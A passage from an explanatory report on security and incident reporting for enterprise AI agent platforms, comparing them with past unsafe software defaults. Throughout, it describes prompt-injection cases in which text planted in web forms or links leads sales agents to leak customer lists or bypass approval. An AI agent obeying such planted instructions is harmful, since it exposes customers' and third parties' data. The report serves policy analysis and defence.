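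Better reports would help investigators tell whether a fault lay in the model or in its configuration. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and the companies using agents keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and make them available to investigators on request. For the refrigeration company's agent, the log might show that the model followed a stranger's instructions, and the list of tools would show why it could reach the customer list.

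### Reporting duties in December 2026

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | First deadline | Main gap for a hosted agent platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Vendors that build on another company's model |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and devices sold in the EU | An actively exploited flaw or a severe security incident | 24 hours | Standalone cloud services, unexploited flaws |
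| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Ordinary data leaks |
| US securities rules | Listed companies | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides it is material | Flaws and smaller incidents |

A stranger might use the refrigeration company's web form to obtain its customer list. The AI Act places the duty in the table on the model's developer, which may never see the leak. A serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A leak of personal data might fit the last category, but this is debatable. The Act has a separate duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants,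 but a sales agent isn't normally one.

The voluntary code that OpenAI and others signed adds deadlines but also has gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the thousands of edits to the German site didn't clearly count as either a security breach or serious harm.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and are the only ones in the table that cover vulnerabilities. They apply to products such as a desktop app, along with any cloud processing the app needs. An agent platform that customers use only through a browser usually isn't covered. Even for an installed app, the maker has to report a flaw only after learning that someone is exploiting it, so a researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger the duty. The reports go to authorities, though makers must also inform affected users.

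SB 53 targets catastrophes. Its critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries from loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that substantially raises catastrophic risk. A leaked customer list falls far below that threshold. After the wiki episode, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that US transparency laws so far "wouldn't actually cover these events".

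US securities rules require companies to report incidents publicly only if they are important enough to influence investors. Salesforce takes in more than $11 billion a quarter, so the loss of one customer's list would rarely qualify. If the refrigeration company's shares were listed in the United States, the same leak could matter enough to its investors that it would have to report it, even though the data was on Salesforce's systems.

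Older data protection law would probably do more in this example. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a vendor that learns of a breach of personal data must tell its customer without undue delay, and the customer generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator. But these duties apply only once someone notices the breach, and the regulation doesn't require a vendor to announce a flaw it fixed before anyone was known to have exploited it.

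The Australian review that followed the Medicare breach recommended considering "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government accepted all 18 recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government wants a new regulator to penalise AI companies that don't notify it rapidly of cybersecurity incidents, but doesn't expect to introduce the legislation until 2027.

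### Whether disclosure speeds fixes or costs sales

The best evidence that publication changes vendors' behaviour comes from older software. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) used records from CERT, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, and SecurityFocus, a security website. They found that disclosure made a vendor that hadn't yet patched a flaw nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. For example, if an undisclosed flaw had a steady 1% chance of being patched each day, disclosure would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40. Vendors also responded faster to more severe flaws.

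Publishing a flaw before it is fixed can lead to a faster patch, but it also gives attackers time to use the flaw, so customers aren't always better off. Coordinated disclosure is meant to get the faster patch without that risk by warning the vendor that publication is coming. It doesn't always work. Microsoft still hadn't fixed the Copilot audit-log problem when Korman rediscovered it, a year after Michael Bargury of Zenity had disclosed it. After Korman's private report, Microsoft scheduled a full fix within about six weeks.

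*An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (Telang and Wattal, 2007) found that a software vendor lost about 0.6% of its market value on average when someone announced a flaw in its product. The loss was larger in competitive markets, for small vendors, and when no patch was ready. The larger loss in competitive markets gives some support to the idea that competition discourages openness, since the same announcement costs a vendor more when customers can easily switch. The larger loss without a patch gives vendors a reason to keep a flaw secret until the fix is ready, but less reason to do so afterward.

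Share prices reflect what investors expect and don't measure lost sales. The available sales figures for enterprise agents don't show that published flaws reduced sales. Agentforce's recurring revenue rose 240% in a year when outside researchers published both ForcedLeak and PipeLeak. It might have grown faster without them, and because outsiders announced both flaws, the figure can't show what would happen to a vendor that disclosed its own.

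Embarrassment is the better-documented motive for silence. Reuters linked OpenAI's silence about the wiki to criticism it was already facing, and even a company without competitors might have wanted to avoid more criticism. OpenAI avoided it only briefly, because outsiders had documented the edits. A vendor that quietly fixes a flaw in its own cloud is less likely to be found out, since most of the evidence is on its own servers.

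## What earlier enterprise software shows

Long before anyone sold AI agents, vendors of business software shipped unsafe defaults and corrected them later. Enough time has passed since some of those corrections to tell how long they took and whether they worked.

### Windows servers and the memo of January 2002

Internet Information Services (IIS) is Microsoft's web server, the program that sends out a website's pages. On Windows NT 4.0, a company had to install it separately. Windows 2000 Server installed it automatically, according to Microsoft's *Government and Industry Groups Warn “Code Red” Internet Worm Ready* (2001), so a company could be running a web server without having chosen to.

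In July 2001 a worm called Code Red began spreading through IIS. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) traces the flaw it exploited to an error in a single line of code. The worm copied itself from one computer to the next without any action by users, according to GAO (2001), the US government's audit office. Code Red reportedly made the White House change its website's address, forced the Defense Department to shut its public sites briefly and delayed FedEx deliveries, according to testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2001).

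A second worm, Nimda, followed in September. The Register (2001) reported that the research firm Gartner then advised companies hit by both worms to look immediately at rival web servers such as Apache. Competition favoured security in this case. Buyers usually struggle to tell which vendor has been more careful, but two worms in three months gave Microsoft's customers clear evidence.

Microsoft had begun to respond before it made security a company-wide priority. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the security engineer Michael Howard recalls that the team behind .NET, a new platform for developers, paused its work in late 2001 to train staff and look for flaws. On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates made security the whole company's highest priority in a memo on "Trustworthy Computing", reprinted in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002).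 When staff had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, Gates wrote, "we need to choose security". He gave a commercial reason, that great features wouldn't matter unless customers trusted the software.

Microsoft then had 8,500 engineers stop writing new code and review Windows. eWeek's *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* reports that Gates expected the review to last a month, but it took nearly two. The security effort cost more than $100 million in six months, which Microsoft could easily afford with a net income of more than $1.5 billion in a single quarter.

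The delay to Microsoft's next server system may have cost more. Microsoft had hoped to release it by the end of 2001, but by the time Gates wrote the memo it had moved the date to the first half of 2002. *Security Initiative Delays .Net Server* (Galli, 2002) reports that Microsoft postponed the release again at the end of February and named Trustworthy Computing as one reason. In *Windows .NET Server Delayed*, the analyst Cherry (2002) suspected that other development problems had contributed. Windows Server 2003 went on sale on 24 April 2003, about ten months after the first half of 2002 had ended. The code review accounts for only about two of those months.

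Windows Server 2003 left IIS off by default. *Development Impacts of Security Changes in Windows Server 2003* (Howard, 2003) lists many other changes. For example, web applications ran with fewer privileges, and shared folders no longer gave everyone write access by default, because Nimda had copied itself into such folders. Some of these changes broke existing programs. Installers that relied on a running web server failed, and programs could no longer save files in the disk's top folder unless an administrator was using them. Developers at other companies therefore had to do some of the work that Microsoft's correction required.

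The faulty line of code was an oversight, but Microsoft probably chose to install IIS by default, since Windows NT 4.0 had left it out. The likely motive was convenience, because many web applications relied on IIS and needed no extra setup if it was already there. Competition may have strengthened that motive, as customers are more likely to use a web server they already have. In his memo, Gates admits that Microsoft had put its effort into new features, but he doesn't blame rivals.

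### Whether the security push worked

Microsoft turned its emergency review into a routine called the Security Development Lifecycle. Product teams had to work out during design how someone might attack the software, then check the code for flaws as they wrote it. Before release, a separate security team reviewed the product.

The early results looked good. Microsoft issued 62 security bulletins (notices of fixes) for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, according to eWeek. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) reports that the new version of IIS needed only one bulletin in its first two years, for a component that was off by default. Lipner and Howard, who worked on the programme at Microsoft, still called it premature to make conclusive claims from small samples and short periods. *Adversarial Machine Learning* cites later comparisons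 that found 45% fewer reported flaws in Windows Vista than in Windows XP, and 91% fewer in SQL Server 2005 than in SQL Server 2000.

Other things could have lowered these counts. Steve Lipner told eWeek that the new process had "driven security researchers to look elsewhere". He meant this as praise, but when researchers search less, they report fewer flaws. *Qubes OS Security in the Public Record* (2026) also notes that counts depend on what vendors choose to disclose, when they patch and how they report flaws.

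The fairest test compares versions of the same product, which removes most differences in features and customers. Lipner and Howard did this for SQL Server and Exchange, Microsoft's email server, by counting security bulletins for equal periods before and after an update that included the results of a security review. But products may also become safer with age. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) describes a study of the operating system OpenBSD in which reports of flaws dating from the original code fell significantly over 7.5 years. Another study it describes found that people kept discovering flaws in the web servers IIS and Apache at a roughly steady rate, and concluded that finding and fixing flaws might not improve security much.

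Microsoft may also have been lucky. Russ Cooper, who edited a mailing list on Windows security, called 2002 "an incredibly quiet year" for flaws in Microsoft's existing operating systems, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003). Windows Server 2003 wasn't on sale yet, so its new defaults can't have been the cause, though patches from the code review might have helped.

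The improvement in IIS is the most convincing result because it depends least on counting flaws. A web server that is turned off can't spread a worm, however many flaws it contains. The fall from 62 security bulletins to 24 is encouraging, but nobody can say how much of it the security push caused.

### Office macros and the 25-year default

A macro is a small program stored in a document, such as one that replaces a company's old name throughout a report. Microsoft has offered macros in Office since the mid-1990s, and criminals soon began using them to install malware, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft is blocking these macros in Office to boost your PC security* (2022). Office later showed a warning, but the reader could dismiss it with one click. Sophos' *That didn't last* (2022) describes how attackers' documents often explained which button to press, sometimes with an arrow pointing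 to it.

IT Brew's *After some block and forth Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022) gives two measures of the damage. In the first quarter of 2022, the security company Expel found that 82% of the incidents it classed as early-stage ransomware attacks began with a Word macro or a compressed JavaScript file. Another security company, Netskope, reported that malicious Office files made up 31% of the malware downloads it blocked.

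In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default. Criminals had been abusing macros for about 25 years, and administrators could already block them in files from outside the company. The change was due to start reaching customers in April, according to Thurrott (2022). Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* (2022) reported that Microsoft then withdrew the change because of user feedback and restarted it on 27 July.

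The brief withdrawal suggests that compatibility was the main obstacle. Companies relied on macros for everyday work, and any default strict enough to stop criminals would also stop some of that work. A rushed release can't explain a setting that stayed in place through so many new versions of Office. Competition might still explain part of it, since macros make it harder for a company to switch to a rival's software and Microsoft would have been reluctant to break them.

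The effect of the block is hard to measure. Expel's 82% figure includes JavaScript files, which the block doesn't stop. Criminals can also switch to other file types, so a fall in macro attacks would overstate how much safer customers had become.

### Power Apps portals and 38 million records

Microsoft's Power Apps lets employees with little programming experience build business software, including public websites called portals. A health department could build a portal where people book vaccinations. Anyone should be able to see which appointments are available, but only authorised staff should see who has booked one.

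Portals stored such data in tables whose permissions kept strangers out. But portals displayed the data through lists, which did not apply those permissions unless the builder turned on a separate setting. If the builder left that setting off and turned on a data feed, which lets other programs retrieve a list, anyone who knew the feed's web address could read the whole list.

The security company UpGuard came across an exposed portal on 24 May 2021 and then searched for more. UpGuard's *By Design* (2021) reports that the company found 38 million exposed records of personal information across 47 organisations, including American Airlines, several US state and city bodies, and Microsoft itself. One of Microsoft's portals exposed 332,000 records of people on its payroll.

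UpGuard reported the problem to Microsoft on 24 June. Microsoft closed the case five days later because it considered the behaviour "by design". It later defended Connected Agents in Copilot Studio in a similar way. After the case was closed, UpGuard spent weeks contacting the affected organisations itself. By the time it published its findings on 23 August, Microsoft had released a tool for checking portals and decided to turn on permissions by default in new ones.

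Exposure doesn't mean that anyone stole the data. In Indiana, where the exposure affected almost 750,000 people, the state used Microsoft's logs to confirm that only UpGuard had accessed the data. It had to get the logs from Microsoft because customers couldn't see them directly.

This case is strong evidence against shipping a risky default and relying on customers to heed a warning in the documentation. Microsoft's documentation was accurate, yet several government bodies and some of Microsoft's own teams reviewed the security of their portals without noticing the problem. Customers such as county health offices are unlikely to understand a default that confused teams at the company that designed it.

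Convenience probably explains part of the design, because some portals exist to publish data. It also seems likely that part of it was a mistake, since a builder would expect permissions on a table to apply wherever its data appeared. Nothing in UpGuard's account suggests that a rival's launch influenced the design. But an employee could build a portal quickly without knowing about the extra setting, and vendors sell such tools partly on that speed.

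The new default didn't end the leaks. *Microsoft Power Pages* (Costello, 2024) described data exposed in the product's successor, this time because organisations had given anonymous visitors too many permissions. One company providing services to Britain's National Health Service exposed more than 1.1 million records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Power Pages Misconfiguration Leads to Data Exposure*. A safe default protects builders who change nothing, but builders have to open up some data for a public website to work, and they can open too much.

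### What Zoom and Microsoft gained by stopping

On 1 April 2020 the video-meeting company Zoom announced that it would add no new features for 90 days while it fixed its security and privacy problems. Its daily users had grown from 10 million in December to 200 million in March, according to Neowin's *Zoom to fix security and privacy issues in 90-day feature freeze*. Eric Yuan, the chief executive, said the company had built its product mainly for enterprises. A company's IT department can set rules for meetings, but the new users included families and schools that often had nobody to set them.

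Uninvited strangers were disrupting Zoom meetings, a practice known as "Zoombombing". Android Central's *Zoom apologizes over security and privacy issues* also lists problems with how the Mac app installed itself, data shared with Facebook, and a directory that exposed thousands of people's personal details. Zoom had described its encryption inaccurately as well.

Zoom made some corrections within days. By the time it announced the halt, it had removed the Facebook code from its iPhone app and dropped a feature that tracked participants' attention, according to Arizona State University's *Zoom Update* (2020). A week into the halt, Zoom (2020) announced a council of security chiefs from other companies and hired Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, as an adviser. After three weeks it announced version 5.0, with stronger encryption for meetings.

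The halt delayed other features by up to three months, but its effect on sales is almost impossible to isolate. Demand had just grown twentyfold because of the pandemic, so Zoom could have lost customers to rivals and still reported rapid growth. The halt also hurt Zoom less than it would have a few months earlier, when the company was still trying to win those users.

Zoom's meeting controls seem to have been weak for convenience, since a meeting is easier to join without a password or waiting room. The Facebook code and the inaccurate description of encryption look more like oversights. Competition may have encouraged Zoom to make meetings easy to join, but the immediate problem was that a product for companies suddenly had very different users.

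Microsoft stopped earlier with Recall, a feature that regularly saves images of a computer's screen so that the user can search for anything they have seen. It introduced Recall on 20 May 2024 as an exclusive feature of its new Copilot+ PCs, which were due on 18 June. Microsoft had called security its top priority 17 days before it introduced Recall.

Critics pointed out that the saved images would contain almost everything a person did on the computer. Anyone who broke into the computer would find all of this in one place. According to HotHardware's *Microsoft Flips Off AI Recall After Alarming Privacy Backlash Concerns*, the researcher Alexander Hagenah showed that extracting the data took little skill, describing the method as "very basic SQLite parsing" (reading a common type of database file).

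On 7 June, before any customer had received Recall, Microsoft announced that it would be off by default. Users would also have to confirm their presence through Windows Hello, which recognises a face or fingerprint, before searching the images. Microsoft added encryption for the search database and kept the saved images encrypted until the user signed in. Six days later, it withdrew Recall from the 18 June launch and moved it to a programme for volunteer testers, according to its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024). When those testers received it, they also had to enable disk encryption and a check that the computer had started with trusted software, according to Thurrott's *Recall and Click to Do Launch in Preview for Dev Channel Testers*.

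Because Microsoft withdrew Recall, the new computers went on sale without one of the features meant to set them apart. Any effect on sales is hard to separate from the effects of price and other features, and if Recall had stayed, the criticism might have put some buyers off. But Microsoft avoided exposing ordinary customers to Recall's first design.

Recall is the case in which a launch date most plausibly mattered. Microsoft could probably have included the main corrections from the start, since it announced them only 18 days after introducing the feature and they relied partly on Windows Hello, which it already had. But the date was tied to the launch of its own computers, which isn't by itself evidence of a race.

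### How quickly each weakness was corrected

| Case | Weakness | Time to correction | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server | Web server on by default | 21 months from Code Red to Windows Server 2003 | Convenience |
| Office macros | One click ran a macro from the internet | About 25 years from the first abuse | Compatibility |
| Power Apps portals | Lists ignored table permissions | Two months from UpGuard's report to the announced change | Convenience, oversight |
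| Zoom | Weak meeting controls, misdescribed encryption | Days to weeks from the public criticism | Convenience, oversight |
| Recall | On by default, saved data easy to extract | 18 days from introduction to the announced changes | Convenience, perhaps a launch date |

The shortest delays followed intense publicity about a new or suddenly popular product. Macros did harm for much longer, but companies had come to depend on them. This is a reason to correct an agent's defaults early. A company that has run hundreds of agents on their builders' credentials for five years will resist a change, just as Office users resisted losing macros.

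None of these accounts describes a manager dropping a safeguard because a competitor was about to launch. Competition more plausibly affected security by encouraging companies to make products that had many features and were easy to start using. After Code Red and Nimda, it also gave Microsoft a reason to improve security, because customers could switch to other products.

### Where agents differ

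Four of the five cases come from Microsoft, so they may reveal as much about one company as about the software industry. They are also famous because something went wrong. A vendor that delayed its product to make it safe, and then lost its customers to a faster rival, would have caused no scandal and might be forgotten. So we can't tell from these cases how often caution ruins a company. Microsoft and Zoom could survive a pause, which may not be true of a small company selling its first agent.

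The comparison still holds for unsafe defaults. Turning off a web server that few customers need is much like removing an agent's access to records it doesn't use, and a vendor can do either without new research. When Microsoft corrected Power Apps, it turned on permissions for newly created portals, but owners of existing portals still had to check their own settings. A safer default for new agents would likewise leave existing agents unchanged unless the vendor changed them too.

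Lipner and Howard's ranking of their own methods also applies to agents. Their security team considered the most valuable step to be threat modelling, which means listing what an attacker might want, how they could reach it and what would stop them, ideally before anyone writes the code. They thought penetration testing was a poor way to find and fix flaws. If testers found many flaws just before release, the right response was to return to the earlier stages that should have prevented them. Closing routes out of Copilot one at a time, as researchers find them, is closer to relying on penetration testing than to threat modelling.

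The comparison fails for prompt injection, which has no equivalent of the query parameters that Howard recommended against SQL injection in 2003. During a two-month halt like Microsoft's, developers could still find shared secrets, weak identity checks and forgotten routes for sending data out, but prompt injection, the central problem, would remain unsolved.

Agents also remove a chance to stop an attack. A criminal who sends a Word document has to persuade someone to open it and click to run the macro. Many people do, but training can increase the number who don't. An agent that starts whenever an email arrives reads the attacker's message without anyone deciding whether to trust it. Code Red is the closer precedent because it needed no click either, but it depended on one specific flaw, which a patch could close.

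Software keeps growing while engineers secure it. James Forshaw, a security researcher who has studied Windows for two decades, wrote in Microsoft's retrospective that exploitable bugs had become harder to find, "and yet there are more places to look". Agent vendors add more places for bugs with each new tool or connection.

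## How buyers, auditors and regulators push for stronger safeguards

Competition can also favour safeguards. Companies that buy agents often have security staff, negotiate their contracts and already use several vendors' software. They can refuse an agent that exposes customer data, or move its work to another platform. If enough of them do, a vendor with better controls takes sales from its rivals, and vendors start to compete partly on how soon they can finish those controls.

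Vendors say buyers have begun to push for stronger safeguards. Salesforce said in 2025 that poor visibility into agents was holding customers back. On 1 May 2026 Microsoft told the companies that resell its software that customers were "no longer asking what AI can do" but how to deploy it securely and govern it. Both vendors were selling control products at the time, so these statements are sales pitches, but they suggest that at least some buyers care about controls.

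For this to work, buyers have to find out how risky an agent is before they pay for it.

### What a buyer checks before signing

The trial is the only usual step in buying business software that tests the agent itself. If the refrigeration company were choosing a platform for its sales agent, it would send each vendor a security questionnaire, ask for certificates, try the product and negotiate a contract that caps what the vendor must pay if something goes wrong.

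Security questionnaires can run to hundreds of questions about encryption, backups and which employees can see customers' data. Many date from before agents, so a vendor can answer every question truthfully without mentioning prompt injection. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, added a questionnaire for AI in 2025, but vendors still answer it themselves. The refrigeration company would learn more by asking whose credentials an agent uses by default, which actions need approval, and whether an agent's owner can see which other agents call it. In early 2026, Microsoft's answer to the last question would have revealed a weakness.

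Buyers learn little about an agent's safeguards from certificates, since an auditor can complete a SOC 2 report without testing for prompt injection. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers how a company organises its AI work, including risk assessment. A vendor can meet the standard and still ship an agent with risky default settings.

In the trial, the company can put a hidden instruction into its own web form and see what the agent does. This takes an afternoon, but a clean result doesn't prove much. If an attack works 2.4% of the time, the lowest rate in PromptArmor's test, a company that submits 20 forms has a 62% chance of seeing every attack fail. Trials also tend to use sample data and few tools, so the agent that passes may have much less access than the one the company later runs.

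A buyer can ask for a contract that requires the vendor to report incidents promptly, fix flaws by set deadlines and give warning before changing a default setting. A bank that spends millions may get these terms, but a small company usually has to accept the vendor's standard ones.

Those standard terms commonly cap the vendor's total liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, a formula Salesforce has used in its standard agreement. If the refrigeration company pays $60,000 a year and a leak costs it $500,000 in investigations, legal fees and lost business, it could recover at most $60,000, even if the vendor was entirely at fault. Large customers sometimes negotiate a higher cap for data breaches. In the release-time model, a low cap reduces what a late fix costs the vendor, so the vendor releases earlier and with more flaws. The supermarkets whose records leaked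 had no say in the cap because they weren't party to the contract.

### What surveys of security staff show

Security leaders worry about agents. In Salesforce's *New Research Finds Strong Data Foundation and Governance Capabilities Key to Businesses* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 IT security leaders, 55% weren't fully confident that they had the right guardrails to deploy agents. Only 47% were fully confident they could deploy them in line with regulations.

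"Not fully confident" is a broad category that includes people with only slight doubts. Salesforce also reported that every respondent named at least one security concern that agents could improve, which suggests the question was easy to agree with. Still, the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate doubts about a product it was selling. It announced Agentforce 3, with its new console, less than six weeks later.

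Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* reported in February 2026 that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies have active agents, while only 47% of organisations have security controls specific to generative AI. These figures seem to show an alarming gap. TechTarget's *AI agents are running wild* combines them, stating that 80% of Fortune 500 firms are deploying agents but "only 47% report having formal security controls in place".

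The figures describe different organisations at different times:

| | Agent use | Security controls |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | More than 80% | 47% |
| Population | Fortune 500 companies | Organisations in several countries |
| Method | Microsoft's records of use | Online survey of 1,725 data security leaders |
| Date | Last 28 days of November 2025 | 16 July to 11 August 2025 |
| What counted | An agent built in Copilot Studio or Agent Builder and used at least once | Controls specific to generative AI |

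The survey result could have been 47% even if every Fortune 500 company had such controls. The 80% figure is also weak evidence of how much companies rely on agents, since a company counted if it had one working agent that somebody used once in four weeks. And a company's chatbot controls might not limit an agent's permissions.

*Cyber Pulse* also reports that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned agents at work. This figure comes from a survey of security leaders that the research firm Hypothesis Group ran for Microsoft, although TechTarget presents it as something employees reported themselves. Security leaders would have difficulty counting agents that employees hide from them.

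### Whether worried buyers walk away

A worried buyer can influence a vendor only by delaying a purchase, refusing it or leaving. The research firm Gartner predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. The forecast doesn't separate these reasons, and a company that drops an agent because it costs too much gives the vendor a reason to cut the price, not to add an approval step.

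A vendor's pricing affects how much revenue it loses when a customer hesitates. Salesforce launched Agentforce at $2 per conversation. Under that kind of pricing, a customer that keeps its agent in a small pilot until it trusts the controls pays much less than one that runs it everywhere. A customer that buys a yearly licence for every employee pays the same however much it uses its agents, so the vendor may not notice the hesitation until renewal.

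Sales suggest that many buyers didn't wait for stronger safeguards. Agentforce sold quickly while Command Center was still unfinished, and its revenue kept rising in the year when researchers published ForcedLeak and PipeLeak. Some customers may have bought agents only for low-risk jobs, but sales totals wouldn't show this.

Insurers could push harder than individual buyers, because they can set the same condition for thousands of companies. In the early 2020s, many cyber insurers began to require a second proof of identity at login before they would cover a company. With AI, some insurers have so far chosen to exclude risks instead. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions that remove certain harms caused by generative AI from a company's general liability coverage. An exclusion gives the company more reason to be careful,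 but without requiring specific safeguards.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, takes a more demanding approach by combining insurance for agents with an audit against its own standard. If such policies spread, a vendor could gain customers by passing the audit. For now, these policies are a small part of the market, and a data leak would more often fall under an ordinary cyber policy.

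### Safeguards that cost extra

Buyers who want better controls may have to pay for them separately. Microsoft sells Agent 365, its main set of controls for agents, for $15 per user per month, or $18,000 a year for a company with 100 users. Microsoft also includes Agent 365 in Microsoft 365 E7, a $99 bundle with its Copilot assistant and security tools.

| Purpose | Included with a Microsoft cloud subscription | Requires Agent 365 |
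|---|---|---|
| Find agents | Agent identities, registry, discovery of AI on employees' computers | Map of agents, lists copied from other vendors' platforms |
| See what they do | Basic usage figures, audit logs | Advanced usage figures, agent-specific data risks |
| Limit what they do | Approve, block or delete an agent, choose who may use it | Limits on tools, access, data sharing and network connections |
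| Respond to attacks | Block unsanctioned agents on employees' computers | Detect, block and investigate threats |

The free controls mostly let an administrator find an agent and switch it off. The paid ones limit what an agent can do while it runs, which would matter if the sales agent read a hostile web form. Copilot Studio has some limits of its own, so a customer without Agent 365 still has some protection. Microsoft lists audit logs under both the free and the paid controls without explaining the difference, so a buyer can't tell from the list exactly what the paid controls add.

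Agent 365 became harder to buy after its launch. On 1 May 2026, Microsoft's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026) said that customers needed no particular licence first, though some security features would be limited. By 13 August, Microsoft required large customers to have Microsoft 365 E5, its more expensive office and security package, or the cheaper E3 with two added security suites. In Microsoft's example, a company with 8,500 users can license only 3,500 of them, because the other 5,000 have Copilot but lack the required security products.

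Microsoft says Agent 365 depends on those products. Without them, for instance, it can't detect agents running on employees' computers or investigate threats from agents in the cloud. The requirement therefore stops customers from paying for controls that wouldn't fully work. But a company on E3 now has to buy two or three products to get limits that it might reasonably expect to come with the agents. Existing contracts keep the old terms until renewal.

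Before the launch, a customer asked on a Microsoft community page why Agent 365 needed another licence when it seemed to build on products customers already had, and what would happen to organisations that didn't buy it. Agent 365 is supposed to give companies an overview of their agents, but Microsoft concedes that its licensing guidance is hard to follow because administrators have limited information about which employees use which agents. A company may therefore struggle to work out how many licences it needs.

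The best argument for charging for controls is that the revenue pays engineers to build them. It also gives a vendor a reason to add features every year, since it would earn nothing directly from improving free controls. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, expects Agent 365 to keep receiving features that weren't finished at launch. Charging also leaves room for other companies, which would find it difficult to compete against the platform's own console if it were free.

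But charging also gives a vendor a reason to leave the basic product weaker, since customers who feel safe without the console won't buy it. Companies that don't pay also put other people's data at risk. The refrigeration company might decide that $18,000 is too much to spend on protecting its supermarkets' records, and the supermarkets would never learn of it.

Outside pressure has moved a safeguard from a paid product to the basic one before. In June 2023 the US State Department discovered that hackers were reading its email, using a log that came only with Microsoft's more expensive licences. Many other customers didn't have that log and couldn't have discovered the hacking themselves. The next month, after working with the US cybersecurity agency, Microsoft announced that it would give more customers detailed logs at no extra charge. Buyers had known for years that the logs cost extra,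 but Microsoft changed the policy only after the break-in.

### Rules that apply before release

As of December 2026, the main official efforts to influence AI before release focus on the companies that develop models. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, including with simulated attacks, and reduce any risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. They don't need permission to release a model, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself, order changes, restrict its sale or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

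These powers reach agent platforms only indirectly. A model's developer must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do, so Salesforce should be able to learn about a model's weaknesses before putting it into Agentforce. Salesforce doesn't take on the developer's duties by adding tools and instructions, because the Commission's guidance treats a company that modifies a model as its developer only if the changes use more than about a third of the computing power that trained the original. Where one company develops both the model and the agent, as OpenAI does with its workspace agents, the Commission can supervise the agent too. But the Act sets few requirements for an ordinary sales agent beyond telling people that they are dealing with an AI, so the Commission would have little to enforce.

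The United States has relied on voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 executive order set up government access to the most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, an earlier draft had proposed 90 days, and President Trump put off signing it after the industry objected. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the signed order.

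A waiting period that applies to every developer should hurt each one less than a delay it chooses alone, because its rivals have to wait too. The industry still fought for a shorter period. Developers may have feared that foreign rivals wouldn't wait, or they may have wanted their revenue two months sooner, which even a company without rivals would want.

On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) describes a document of fewer than 400 words with four main points, including a promise to prevent AI from hacking other systems "in unintended ways". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies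 were already taking some of the steps or had promised them.

The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has now agreed to do:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

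The auditors may therefore start a month before there are standards to check against. They have no deadline for finishing, and the list doesn't include publishing their findings. A company choosing an agent in February might know who audits OpenAI but not whether the auditor found anything wrong.

The accord has no penalties either. Trump called it "morally binding". Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". The French lawyer Eric Barbry told the news agency AFP that an audit wouldn't stop incidents, but that companies can't simply ignore a voluntary code when calls for regulation are growing. Because the deadline is public, it will at least be obvious if one of the six fails to hire an auditor.

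The six signatories don't include Salesforce, ServiceNow, Microsoft or Amazon, whose agent platforms all had flaws or risky defaults. Amazon's AgentCore starter toolkit, for example, gave new agents overly broad permissions. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text, but neither company signed, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Among the signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell agent products, which their auditors could choose to examine. But the commitments concern the safety of models, so an auditor could assess that thoroughly without examining OpenAI's agent builder, where a web link could switch off approval.

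Customers of the other platforms may still benefit if the audits lead to models that resist injection better, since many platforms run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But a better model wouldn't fix flaws in the platform itself, such as the secret that all ServiceNow customers shared in BodySnatcher.

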